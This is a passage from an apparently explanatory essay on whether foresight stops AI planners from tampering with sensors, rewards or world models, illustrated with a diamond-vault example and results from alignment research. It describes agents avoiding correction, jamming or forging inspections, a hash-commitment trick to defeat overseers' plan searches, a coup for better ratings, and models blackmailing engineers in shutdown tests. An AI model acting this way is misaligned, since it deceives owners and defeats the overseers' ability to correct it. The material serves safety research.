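| The reward function | Rewriting the model that rates the videos | Yes, though the planner may resist having its goal corrected | Learning the goal in a way that the planner's actions cannot bias |
| The feedback that shapes it | Persuading the judges to approve of an empty pedestal | It removes the incentive to obtain an easier goal, but the planner may avoid feedback that would change its goal | The same |
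| The inputs | Hanging up the photograph | No, if the goal reads observations | A goal that reads the planner's world model, or its whole history of actions and observations |

The planner that Christiano and colleagues describe already judges plans by its current rating model, so of these plans only the photograph raises its score. If a plan rewrites the rating model and lets the thief take the diamond, the current model still scores the predicted video, and it gives an empty pedestal a low score. Persuading the judges also fails, because their new opinions would affect only later versions of the model.

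Everitt and colleagues count hanging the photograph in front of the camera as tampering because it changes how the camera's picture relates to the facts that matter for the task, such as whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The camera still shows whatever is in front of its lens. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

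### A wrong goal gets the same protection

Foresight protects a planner's present goal whether or not its designers intended that goal. Everitt and colleagues show this in a version of their small world of rocks and diamonds. The agent is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its initial reward function gives a point for each rock and subtracts one for each diamond. Two tiles reverse these values when the agent steps on them. A third tile represents the user, who corrects the reward function whenever the agent passes.

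An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent steps on the tile for diamonds, so that both objects earn a point, and then collects both. A rock and a diamond in the goal area now earn 2 points per step, where under the original rule they would have cancelled out. An agent that judges by its present goal has no use for the tiles, but what it does about the user depends on how it predicts its own later choices:

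- If it predicts that it will act on whatever goal it has at the time, it walks around the user. A corrected version of itself would collect diamonds, which the present goal counts as a loss.
- If it plans as though its present goal would control all its later actions, it sees nothing to lose from a correction. It neither seeks the user nor avoids the user.

The agent that avoids the user corresponds to the realistic agent of the 2016 theorem, and the agent that accepts correction plans like the ignorant one. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee changes in its own behaviour, which leaves it open to accidental damage but also lets people correct its mistakes. In this case, a planner that looks ahead more completely can be less safe. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers have to decide whether it is more important for the agent to protect its goal from accidents or for the user to be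 able to change that goal.

The 2016 paper lists similar problems for realistic agents. If the designers intend the goal to change as the agent learns, the agent may rewrite itself to stop learning. If they make the agent explore by sometimes taking actions that look inferior, it may remove that behavior.

Ignoring future corrections also has a drawback, because an agent that plans as though its goal will never change may leave itself unable to achieve the next one. In the grid world, the agent can only push objects. While it still earned points for rocks, it might push a diamond into a corner, where it could not get behind it to push it out.

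Omohundro's argument can also fail in the opposite direction, when an agent could better achieve its current goal by changing that goal. Everitt and colleagues show that the argument assumes the goal is private, so others do not react to it directly. If others could read an agent's program, it might adopt a more cooperative goal to win their help. The argument also assumes that feedback about the goal gives the agent no other information about the world. If the user's reactions carried useful information, the agent might change its goal just to see how the user reacted.

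### Learning the goal without steering the lesson

A planner that is unsure of its goal needs feedback from the user, so avoiding the user is a poor strategy. The 2021 paper analyses two ways to let the planner learn without giving it a reason to bias what it learns.

In the first, the agent treats the user's wishes as an unknown fact about the world and the feedback as evidence. The agent then has no reason to forge feedback, because it learns nothing about the user from a message it knows it wrote itself. If the user is trustworthy, the agent goes to the user as soon as it can, learns that the user wants diamonds, and collects them. But seeking evidence can also cause harm, for example if the agent forcibly interrogates the user. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to wishes, and the agent cannot correct mistakes in this specification from experience, because it never observes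 the wishes themselves. A common assumption is that users act more or less rationally to get what they want, but this does not hold for feedback that the agent has corrupted.

In the second method, the agent pursues the goal people would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless course of action, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent's real actions cannot change what that goal would have been. However, the agent has to predict what would have happened, and it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made if it had behaved harmlessly.

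Both methods concern how the agent learns its goal, and neither stops it from putting a photograph in front of its camera. In a variant of the grid world, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. It can tape a small picture of a diamond to its lens for each visible tile. It gets the highest reward by covering all four tiles and then walking to the goal area. The agent has less incentive to do this if it also navigates by the image that determines its reward, because the tape blocks its view of the world. That deterrent disappears if the reward comes from a separate camera, since tampering with that camera doesn't blind the agent.

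In principle, a reward function that depends on the agent's whole history can prevent this. In the grid world, the designers could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, moves right and then stops. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a function exists whenever some fixed way of acting reliably does the task. But to write it, the designers would already need to know what the agent should do, in which case they might as well program the actions directly.

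### Scoring the world model

Hibbard's model-based utility functions are a more practical proposal. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its score from the state of that model. Sensor readings affect the score only as evidence about the environment. Including the agent's actions is essential because an agent that has hung a photograph in front of a camera can then account for the photograph when it infers what is behind it.

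Unlike the earlier hidden-variable example, Hibbard's second example gives the agent a goal about something its sensor shows directly, as the SmartVault's camera shows the diamond. The environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and is then set at random to 0 or 1. Two other variables count the steps. The agent's only sensor shows the bit unless the agent turns on a switch, which makes the sensor show whatever the agent chooses.

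The agent starts with a temporary goal that makes it explore. It discovers that if it overrides the sensor for a step or two and then turns the switch off, the reading returns to its earlier value. Something other than the reading must have stored that value during the override, so the agent's model needs one variable for the bit and another for the sensor.

The agent then adopts its permanent goal, guessing the bit's value at the next step. It scores 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With the sensor working, it always guesses right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, when the bit takes its new value. Its average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. If it leaves the switch on, it never learns the new values and its average falls to 0.5, so it prefers a working sensor.

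Suppose the rule compared the guess with the sensor's reading instead of the bit. The agent could then turn on the switch, make the sensor show the agent's guess, and score 1 at every step. With the same environment, world model and planning depth, changing only the rule means that turning on the switch gains the agent 0.125 per step instead of losing it 0.375.

Hibbard's calculation covers only a switch that stays on. The agent needs just one accurate reading after each random change, so it could falsify the other three readings before the next change without lowering its score. It would gain nothing by doing so, but a person who relied on the same sensor could not be sure its readings were accurate.

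A goal computed from the world model gives the planner a reason to tamper with that model. If a planner scored each future by what it would believe at the time, it could get the highest score by damaging its model until it believed that the diamond was safe. Everitt and colleagues use the same remedy as for the reward function and have the planner judge the future with its current predictive model. The planner can still learn. Hibbard points out that an agent cannot recognise a more accurate model by looking ahead with its old one, and has to choose between models by how well they explain its past observations.

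Hibbard's method depends on how much the designers know about the environment. In chess they know everything, so they can write the goal in terms of the board. If they know nothing, they cannot write a model-based goal at all. Designers know only part of how the physical world works, so they have to describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find it in a model that does not yet exist when they write the description. The description may consist of text, images, sounds or tables of numbers. For the goal "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", the agent's model must contain something that matches John Smith and something that matches his health.

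In the second example, "the environment variable that is observed" has exactly one match. In a richer model, a description may match several things, or it may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The match can also change as the agent learns.

Everitt and colleagues add that a model that learns only to predict observations needs to track the diamond only if some possible future observation would reveal where it is. The grid world meets this condition because the agent can clear its lens and look again. If nothing could ever expose the photograph in the vault, the model could predict every observation correctly without representing what had happened to the diamond, and a goal about the diamond would have nothing in the model to refer to.

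## Whether training produces a goal about the world

Hibbard's designers write their agents' goals by hand. The builders of a real SmartVault could not, because a large neural network's world model has no labelled entry for the diamond. They would have to train the goal into the planner with examples and corrections. But in nearly every example where the diamond is safe, the camera also shows a diamond, so a planner that learned to value the picture would do as well in training as one that learned to value the diamond. Only a planner that values the diamond has the later goal that the second version of the argument from foresight requires.

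### Two ways to answer the same questions

Christiano and colleagues study this ambiguity in a part of the system simpler than a whole planner. They add a reporter to the predictor that forecasts the camera's video. The reporter is a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are truthful, the search can use them to reject plans that only look good on camera.

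People can train the reporter only on cases they can judge. For example, they might let a weak AI run the vault that sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that anyone watching would notice. They hope that a reporter that gets these cases right will also get the subtle ones right.

To find out how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net. This is a network of variables in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. The predictor's net might include the voltage on a wire, what occupies each point in the room, and the video itself. It makes a forecast in three steps:

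1. It fixes the variables for the video so far and the planned actions.
2. It works out the probabilities of all the other variables, given those two.
3. It reads off the probabilities for the rest of the video.

If the predictor's output is that the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with it, information about the tampering must appear somewhere in the second step.

The person's net has different variables. One might be the diamond's location, with the values "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The person sees the list of actions and the whole video, infers the most likely values, and uses them to answer.

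Training could then produce either of two reporters. The *direct translator* converts the values in the predictor's net into values in the person's net. To locate the diamond, it searches for the point in space where the predictor places the diamond and checks which of the person's categories contains that point. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

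When a convincing photograph is in front of the lens, the direct translator reports that the diamond has gone and the human simulator reports that it is on its pedestal. No training case includes a photograph that convincing, so if people label every case correctly, the two give the same answers and training favours neither. But if people mislabel 20 cases out of 10,000, a perfect translator disagrees with 20 labels and a perfect simulator with none. Training then favours the simulator, and a planner that relies on its answers will put a photograph in front of the lens.

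Christiano and colleagues accept that real neural networks are messier than Bayes nets. But they would find it strange if a training method failed on a Bayes net and worked on messier predictors, and they expect the mess to make honest reporting harder, if anything.

A better predictor has more information for the direct translator to report. But a stronger planner also finds plans that people cannot follow, and these are the plans about which the two reporters give different answers. Nothing in the set-up makes training more likely to produce the direct translator as the predictor improves.

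In its post on the Fermat test, the Alignment Research Center considers the worse possibility that no efficient procedure can do the translator's job. The number 561 passes the Fermat test although it is not prime, but the stronger Rabin–Miller test detects this by checking smaller powers. Both 2^560 and 2^280 leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 561, which is consistent with 561 being prime. But 2^140 leaves 67, and 67² also leaves 1. With a prime, only remainders equivalent to 1 or −1 can have a square that leaves 1. Since 67 is neither, 561 must be composite.

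Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found tests like this one, and the post describes no automatic way of turning the weaker test into a stronger one. A predictor might likewise predict good pictures without containing any usable sign of whether a diamond or a photograph produces them. In that case, training could not produce an honest reporter, however good the labels were. The post gives about a 20 per cent chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can always be told apart" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. Its author also knows of no clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no efficient method can distinguish, so the question remains open.

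### What the goal would refer to

John Wentworth describes a related difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). People mostly care about latent variables, which they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. The difficulty is specifying what these variables correspond to in the world, or in the world model of an AI meant to help them.

Wentworth imagines an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks one of these worlds low if the pictures include news photographs of mass graves, but otherwise notices nothing wrong. The AI may conclude that the person prefers genocides to stay out of the news.

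Suppose, for illustration, that a peaceful world is worth 1 to the person and a world with a genocide is worth 0. If the person sees no graves, they allow a 5 per cent chance that something terrible is happening unseen, and rate the world 0.95. An AI that maximises the rating gains 0.95 whether it prevents the genocide or suppresses the photographs, so it suppresses them if that is easier. In symbols, the person cares about u(X), where X includes events they will never see, but the AI has learned to maximise E[u(X) | pictures], the person's estimate of u(X) from the pictures.

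Asking the person to rank the AI's actions instead of the pictures does not solve the problem, because the person would have to predict what those actions lead to. Someone from a premodern society, for example, could not judge a plan involving genetic engineering, because they have no concept of it.

Some latent variables in a person's world model have no counterpart in the AI's. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but an AI with an accurate world model will find no ghosts in it. The AI would predict badly if it adopted the person's world model, but if it keeps its own, the goal may refer to nothing. This adds to the matching problem in Hibbard's proposal, because the designers' description comes from a human world model, which may be wrong.

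Diamonds are an easier case than ghosts. Wentworth accepts that even an alien mind would recognise the pattern we call "tree", because examining one tree tells you about others. The same is probably true of diamonds, so a capable planner's world model is likely to contain a variable that corresponds to them. The builders would still have to get the planner to value that variable instead of the picture. Getting an AI to make people happy is harder, because a smile may hide misery and it is less clear which variable in the AI's model would correspond to happiness.

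### Why better beliefs need not bring better goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that current methods can solve even the diamond case. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he writes that there is no known way to use sense data, rewards and loss functions (the measures of error that training reduces) to point a system's goal at particular things in its environment. He argues that these methods are designed to work only for goals that are fairly simple functions of the data, and that nobody knows a function of a webcam's input that guarantees safety in every world where the webcam shows the right things.

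Yudkowsky accepts that a system might acquire a goal about its environment by accident, as people at least partly did. He claims that designers can't reliably cause this or check that they have. Imitating human ratings more accurately doesn't help, because people make systematic errors and the most accurate model of their ratings reproduces those errors. For the same reason, mislabelled cases favour the human simulator.

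*AGI Ruin* also argues that beliefs and goals improve differently as a system learns. A false belief leads to failed predictions, which training corrects. If a planner expects the inspector on Tuesdays but the visits are on Mondays, it will soon learn its mistake. But a planner that values the picture gets full reward every day the diamond is safe, so it never makes an error that would lead training to change its goal. Further training can therefore improve the world model without changing the goal. Yudkowsky sums this up as "Capabilities generalize further than alignment".

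Another reason good behaviour during training is weak evidence about an AI's goal is that AIs with different goals can behave the same way. Scott Alexander's *Practically-A-Book-Review* (2022) gives the example of a chess AI that wants only its reward signal. Until it is strong enough to seize the signal, it will play very well and behave exactly like an AI that wants to win.

If these arguments are right, making a system more capable does not give it a goal about the world, and may reveal too late that it lacks one. But they do not show that training usually produces a goal about observations. When two goals fit the training data equally well, the one a system adopts depends on what it learns most easily, and Turner thinks this can favour a goal about the diamond itself.

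### An agent that already values diamonds

Turner also starts from the fact that a high training score is compatible with many goals. Suppose an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain object, which is also the only red object around. Selecting for high reward then equally favors agents that reach the object and agents that reach red things. According to *Reward is not the optimization target*, such selection gives no special advantage to agents that want reward. If an agent puts rubbish away in a blue room, it is no more obvious that its early decisions will be about reward than about blue walls.

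*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) turns this view into a detailed story about training an AI to make diamonds. Turner expects many details to be wrong and offers the story as a template. It uses the word "shard" for a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. The story has six steps:

1. The designers train a large model to predict many kinds of data, with more about diamonds than usual. The model forms a concept of a diamond as part of its world model. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
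2. The designers reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects. The concept that best separates the rewarded cases from the penalised ones is "diamond", so training attaches the robot's decisions to that concept.
3. This happens before the robot understands that it is in training. It therefore cannot pretend to want diamonds in order to protect some other goal.
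4. The tasks become harder, from walking to a diamond, through simulated chess, to difficult real-world mazes, and each one ends with a diamond and a reward. The diamond shard contributes to success every time, so it grows stronger and begins to make use of planning.
5. The robot becomes able to predict how its own training will change it. It foresees that some changes would make it care less about diamonds, which would mean fewer diamonds, and it avoids them.
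6. It protects its goal as it improves itself, for example by returning to an earlier version if its values begin to drift.

The fifth step uses the argument from foresight, which relies on the agent judging plans by its present goals. Turner also applies this argument to self-deception. A sufficiently clever agent might find an input that makes its diamond concept respond more strongly than any diamond would. Turner compares this to someone who values time with friends and considers a plan that would make their future self rate that value as perfectly satisfied. Turner expects such a plan to lead to daydreaming, and the person rejects it because they can foresee that they would not be with their friends. On this account, an agent that can think about fooling its own concepts can also see why it shouldn't.

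In this story, the first four steps create the diamond goal and foresight then protects it, so the order matters. If the agent understood its training before it had the goal, it could get high reward by pretending to have the goal, and so preserve a different one. The story therefore needs a period in which the agent is capable enough to have a concept of diamonds but not yet capable enough to manipulate its training.

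Even in the successful version, the agent has several motives. It wants to acquire, produce, be near and see diamonds, and it has weaker motives concerning reward, human approval and winning games. A photograph would not satisfy the motives to acquire or produce diamonds, but it might satisfy the motive to see them. Turner expects the agent to compromise among its motives, mostly in favor of acquiring diamonds, because training strengthened that motive most.

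A wish for diamonds also gives the agent no reason to be honest with people. In Turner's story, the agent could steal diamonds from its makers, but it sees that this would be unwise and waits until it can take over the world. Turner accepts this outcome because the story concerns only whether training can instil a chosen goal. The outcome matters a great deal to the owners of the SmartVault. A photograph would not fool a planner that wanted the diamond for itself, but the planner might hang one up to hide the theft from the owners.

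### Objections to the diamond story

A commenter on Turner's post points out that the story depends on path dependence, meaning that what a network learns early shapes what it learns later. The diamond shard has to become stronger than the other shards early, then keep growing as they weaken. The commenter doubts that this happens in very large networks. Each training step changes such a network only slightly, and the network may generalise well because training strengthens every hypothesis that fits the data, not just one. "Shiny stones" and "things that earn reward" would then remain alongside "diamonds". The commenter adds that larger networks usually train on more data, which might restore the effect.

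The commenter also thought it too good to be true that real training should depart from ideal learning in exactly the ways designers need. Turner replied that this is no reason for the plan to fail, and that reinforcement learning of this kind does not automatically find whichever behaviour earns the most reward. It strengthens what the agent actually tries, so an agent that never tries to seize its reward never learns to do so.

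Training that makes a system broadly capable may also make reward a more likely goal. An agent that only walks towards diamonds will not learn much, so the designers have to add tasks that demand thought, and those tasks may strengthen other motives. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner accepts that a broad mixture of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, since solving mazes and writing sonnets both earn reward. The diamond story reduces this risk by putting a diamond at the end of every task, but the makers of a general assistant have no such object to put at the end of each conversation.

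Turner lists what happens when the agent's world model changes as an open question. A robot that wants to be near diamonds may discover that it is a program spread across a server farm. It's unclear what "near" would then mean to it, or whether the old motive would still become active. Here the pointers problem arises between the agent's old and new world models.

The story also has a more modest goal than Arbital's older puzzle *Diamond maximizer*, which asks for a formula for an agent that, given an impossibly large computer, would create as much diamond as physically possible. Turner thinks an agent that cares only about a single quantity would be extremely hard to get, and asks only for one that makes a lot of diamonds. That would be enough for the argument from foresight, provided the agent cares more about the diamonds than about whatever it would gain by tampering.

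### A goal that training keeps changing

The formal results described earlier assume a fixed scoring rule. A planner that learns by reinforcement may instead rate its plans with a learned value function, which each new reward adjusts. This function can still serve as a fixed rule when the planner chooses a plan. The planner scores predicted futures with its current value function, so if that function favours a diamond in the vault, the planner has no automatic reason to seize the source of its rewards. In this respect it resembles the observation-utility agent.

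But the value function came from rewards, and its ratings can be wrong. If it learned to associate success with the picture, it will rate the photograph highly. The vault then receives a high reward for the photograph, and the next adjustment makes the value function rate photographs even higher. Whatever goal the value function has learned, the planner may also resist corrections, like the agent that walked around the user.

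A learned value function also has to be more than right on average, because one that is adequate for a weak search can be dangerous for a strong one. Suppose a value function badly overrates one plan in 10,000. A planner that considers 100 plans has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering one of these overrated plans, while a planner that considers a million will encounter about 100 of them and may well choose one.

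### How far trained values carry over

Part of this dispute is whether values learned in one setting govern behaviour in another, and recent experiments with language models test this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which earlier versions of Anthropic's model Claude had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of text, then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

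| Training data | Size | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI more often explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

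The advice conversations look least like the tests, since a person faces the dilemma and the AI takes no action. Yet they worked as well as a dataset 28 times the size that closely resembled the tests, and they produced the best result on a separate, broader audit. Their success depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate rose to 19 per cent.

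Training on dilemmas like those in the test carried over poorly to other situations and did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to a particular character. By contrast, training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

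These results count against the most pessimistic view, that training shapes behaviour only in situations like the training examples. But they measure behaviour, so a model that had learned what its evaluators approve of could pass the same tests as one that cared about the people involved. The researchers warn that a model may memorise the constitution without internalising it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) study something closer to the problem of the two reporters. Before the usual fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, they train models on documents that discuss the values the models are meant to have. Two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they read beforehand. The pessimists are right that the examples alone do not determine what a model learns to value, but designers can influence the outcome by other means, as Turner's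 story requires.

However, the experiments do not show that more capable models acquire better goals from the same training. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, whose initial training took place before the blackmail test was published. Later Claude models behaved better, but Anthropic had also changed their safety training, so the improvement cannot be credited to capability alone.

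## Whether a deception has a later cost that the planner can foresee

Training may give a planner a goal about the picture, the diamond, or a mixture of the two. In each case, foresight can deter tampering only if the tampering harms that goal, and only if the harm comes soon enough for the planner to simulate and count it. These are the second and third premises of the argument from foresight. In Ring and Orseau's first set of examples, nothing reacts when an agent uses the delusion box, so the reward-seeking agent has no harm to foresee. A real vault has owners, inspectors and thieves, and any of them could cause the photograph to harm the planner's goal later.

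### A vault with an inspection

The numbers in this example are invented. The planner can guard the diamond, which earns 0.8 points a step on average, or cover the camera with a photograph, which earns 1. An inspector visits at step 5 and has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the photograph if it is up.

The planner simulates H steps, counts them equally and picks the plan with the highest expected total, so H is both the planning depth and the number of steps counted. Its world model predicts the inspection correctly. Covering the camera takes one action and works immediately, whereas it takes several moves in a grid-world experiment described in the next section.

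What the inspection does to the planner's score differs between three cases:

- Case A: if the inspector notices the photograph, the planner loses 10 points, once. The photograph then goes back up and nobody inspects the vault again.
- Case B: if the inspector notices, the owners shut the planner down and it scores nothing from step 5 on.
- Case C: the planner can prevent the inspection, for example by jamming the door, at a cost of 0.5 points.

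Guarding is worth 0.8H in all three cases. Covering the camera is worth H if the planner looks fewer than 5 steps ahead. If it looks 5 or more steps ahead, covering the camera is worth H − 5 in case A, because the expected penalty is half of 10, and 4 + 0.5(H − 4) in case B. Covering the camera and preventing the inspection is worth H − 0.5.

| H | Guard | Cover (case A) | Cover (case B) | Cover and prevent the inspection (case C) |
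|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.4 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 5.6 | 2 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 20 | 20 | 14.5 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 80 | 95 | 52 | 99.5 |

In case A, covering the camera scores higher when the planner looks up to 4 steps ahead, and guarding scores higher from 5 to 24 steps. The argument from foresight predicts this change at 5 steps, where the planner takes the inspection into account and leaves the camera alone. But the two plans tie at 25 steps, and covering scores higher again beyond that, because its extra 0.2 points a step add up to more than the expected penalty.

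The same reversal occurs when the weights shrink with time. If each step has half the weight of the one before, covering the camera gains 0.4 points in total and the expected penalty is only 0.31, so the planner covers it. At 0.9 times the weight, the gain is 2 and the penalty about 3.3, so the planner guards the diamond. At 0.99, the gain is 20 and the penalty 4.8, so it covers the camera again.

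The reversal happens because the planner incurs the penalty only once but collects the gain at every step. If the inspector came back every 5 steps, covering would lose an expected 5 points for each point it gained over guarding, and guarding would score higher at every H of 5 or more. With one visit every 25 steps, the two plans would score the same on average.

A deception may also need upkeep. Christiano and colleagues list ways in which cameras could show happy people when there are none, such as pointing the camera at a moving picture or filming automata built to look human. Making such a scene look normal takes work. In the vault, upkeep of more than 0.2 points a step would make guarding the better plan at every H. A photograph of a diamond needs hardly any upkeep because diamonds do not move, but a convincing film of people going about their lives might need a great deal.

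In case B, guarding earns more than covering if the planner looks at least seven steps ahead, and its lead grows with every further step. A planner that looks five or six steps ahead foresees the inspection, but the loss it foresees is too small to make guarding better. The result also depends on how likely the inspector is to notice the photograph. If that probability is p, covering earns an average of 1 − p a step from step 5 on, against 0.8 for guarding. If p is 25 per cent, guarding earns more only from 21 steps, and if p is 20 per cent or less, covering earns more however far ahead the planner looks.

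### When the planner can stop the inspection

Cases A and B give the planner only two plans. Case C adds a third, covering the camera and jamming the door, which beats guarding at every H of 3 or more. If the planner counts fewer than five steps, covering the camera without jamming the door already wins. Some form of covering therefore wins at every H, and looking further ahead changes only whether the planner also jams the door.

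If prevention took 3 points instead of 0.5, the planner would choose guarding when it looked 5 to 14 steps ahead under case A's penalty, and 7 to 14 steps ahead under case B's shutdown. In both cases, it would choose covering again when it looked more than 15 steps ahead. Even shutdown stops deterring a planner that looks far enough ahead if the planner has a worthwhile way to avoid it.

A harsher punishment also gives the planner more reason to prevent the inspection. At 100 steps, a planner facing the single penalty would give up at most 5 points to stop the inspection, but a planner facing shutdown would give up as many as 20. Owners who try to deter tampering with a heavier punishment may therefore get a planner that works harder to keep the inspector out. Greater capability could make this worse by making prevention easier and by lengthening the period over which the planner benefits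 from it.

The worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider is forging the inspector's report, which is another form of prevention. They think the vault would probably have help from other AI systems. They also give a deliberately silly example of an AI called Cakey, which bakes cakes and learns from ratings of 1 to 10. Once it is intelligent enough, Cakey stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 forever. A coup would take too much effort to be worth one day's better ratings, but it could make sense to a planner that counts ratings over a long future. In this example, looking further ahead makes the coup more attractive.

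### When the loss is the diamond itself

In case D, the planner scores 1 if the diamond is still in the vault at the end of the simulated steps, plus 0.1 for a clean picture. Training might produce such a mixture of goals, as it does in Turner's diamond story. There is no inspector, but a thief comes at step 3. The vault uses the camera to aim its defences, so the thief succeeds with probability 0.6 if the camera is blind and 0.2 if it is not.

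A planner with a depth of 2 doesn't look far enough ahead to predict the thief. It predicts that the diamond will be safe under either plan, so covering the camera is worth 1.1 and guarding the diamond is worth 1, and it covers the camera. With a depth of 3, guarding is worth 0.8, while covering is worth 0.5 (0.4 for the diamond and 0.1 for the picture), so the planner guards the diamond. If nothing else happens later, it makes the same choice at every greater depth.

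The argument from foresight works in this case. If the planner simulates one more step, it chooses differently, for the reason given in the argument. It cannot escape the harm by deceiving anyone, because jamming the door or forging a report would not bring the diamond back.

The result still requires the tampering to put the diamond at risk. Covering the camera raises the chance of theft by 0.4, which outweighs the 0.1 that the picture is worth. If covering it raised the chance only from 0.2 to 0.25, doing so would be worth 0.85 and the planner would cover the camera at any planning depth. The same would happen if the true increase were 0.4 but the world model predicted 0.05.

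### Whether fooling the owners blinds the planner

Case D assumes that the planner and the owners both use the camera. The commenter who argued that a tampering AI blinds itself made the same assumption.

A stronger version of this idea appears in Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to get a predictor to report what it represents about the world. If the owners check the vault with the same sensors and actuators that the AI uses, then any tampering that defeats the check should also leave the AI unable to act effectively. Christiano, who wrote the post, gives three reasons why this could fail:

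- The AI may no longer rely on its original sensors and actuators. It may have built tools, set other processes running or made copies of itself.
- It may tamper in a way that keeps the sensors useful to itself. For example, it could hide the information it needs inside a video that looks harmless to people.
- It may have a motive to tamper even though doing so makes it less able to act.

The third reason applies mainly to planners with observation-based goals. Once such a planner has permanently secured a perfect picture, it may not need to do anything else well. In case D, the planner loses more by losing its sight than it gains from the picture, so it has no motive to secure the picture.

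The first two reasons do affect case D. Suppose the planner installs its own camera before it covers the owners' camera. The chance of theft then stays at 0.2, covering is worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, and guarding is still worth 0.8, so the planner protects the diamond and deceives the owners at every depth. The owners can no longer tell whether the diamond is safe, although it is no less safe than before.

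### As the task gets harder

As described earlier, Christiano replied to the commenter that tampering stays about equally difficult while real tasks get harder. The next table shows how much this matters in the vault example. It keeps the photograph and the inspection as they were and changes only what honest guarding earns, as would happen if the thieves became more skilful.

| Average score for guarding, per step | Guarding wins with a single penalty (case A) | Guarding wins with shutdown (case B) |
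|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | From 5 to 49 steps | From 6 steps |
| 0.8 | From 5 to 24 steps | From 7 steps |
| 0.6 | From 5 to 12 steps | From 21 steps |
| 0.5 | From 5 to 9 steps | Never |

In the last row, even a 50 per cent chance of shutdown doesn't deter the planner at any span, because the photograph earns more than honest work in the first four steps and as much on average from step 5 on.

Christiano did not know whether there is a defence of finite difficulty that holds against attackers of any skill, or whether it would be easier or harder to achieve than tampering. If such a defence exists and is easier, planners capable enough to find it would have little to gain from fooling a sensor with a photograph.

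The two also disagreed about what a tampering AI has to know. The commenter suggested that an AI might tamper by mistake because its world model represents the photograph as a real success. Such an AI would foresee no harm, and the fourth premise would fail. Christiano thought successful tampering was unlikely to happen this way, because the details that make a deception work differ from those that make the task succeed, and a planner that confused the two would get the deception wrong. His reply supports the hope that a competent deceiver represents the consequences of its deception, but it does not show that the deceiver would have a reason to avoid them.

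### The successor that guards the deception

In case B, a successor AI might maintain the false picture and cut the chance of detection from 50 to 5 per cent. Over 100 steps, this would raise the value of covering from 52 to 95.2, which is more than the 80 for guarding.

The commenter thought that building a successor would expose the plan. Until the successor starts work, changing a few actions would be enough to alter its instructions, so that the camera showed something impossible, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, instead of a perfect picture. Overseers who searched among similar plans would find this version and see that something in the plan controls the camera. They could then reject the plan in advance, without understanding how the tampering works. A check made once the successor is running would come too late.

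The Alignment Research Center's post describes the general form of this idea as detecting covert tampering by its resemblance to visible tampering, then constructs a case in which this fails. The AI first installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions have a particular hash, a short code computed from data so that finding different data with the same code is practically impossible. The overseers may look for a similar plan that tampers visibly, for example by changing action 34,279. But any changed sequence has a different hash, so the device stops the AI, no tampering takes place, and every plan close to the covert one looks harmless.

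The commenter anticipated a weaker form of this trick, in which the AI burns a hash of its successor's goal into a wall before building the successor. Someone could defeat that by altering the unfinished successor to check a hash on the ceiling instead. Christiano's version is harder to defeat because the AI commits to its own actions.

A real vault is unlikely to behave like this, and Christiano's post presents its cases as possible without estimating how probable they are. It also gives a more natural case, in which the environment is so chaotic that the AI has to choose its action at step 17 to suit what it will do at step 140. Changing only the later action would then spoil the plan without revealing it. In the discussion, Christiano still called the search for similar, visible tampering very important in practice. He also saw an advantage in cases where an AI relies on a successor, because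 the AI has to predict what the successor will do, which gives overseers a second line of reasoning to question.

### Sensors that do not count towards the score

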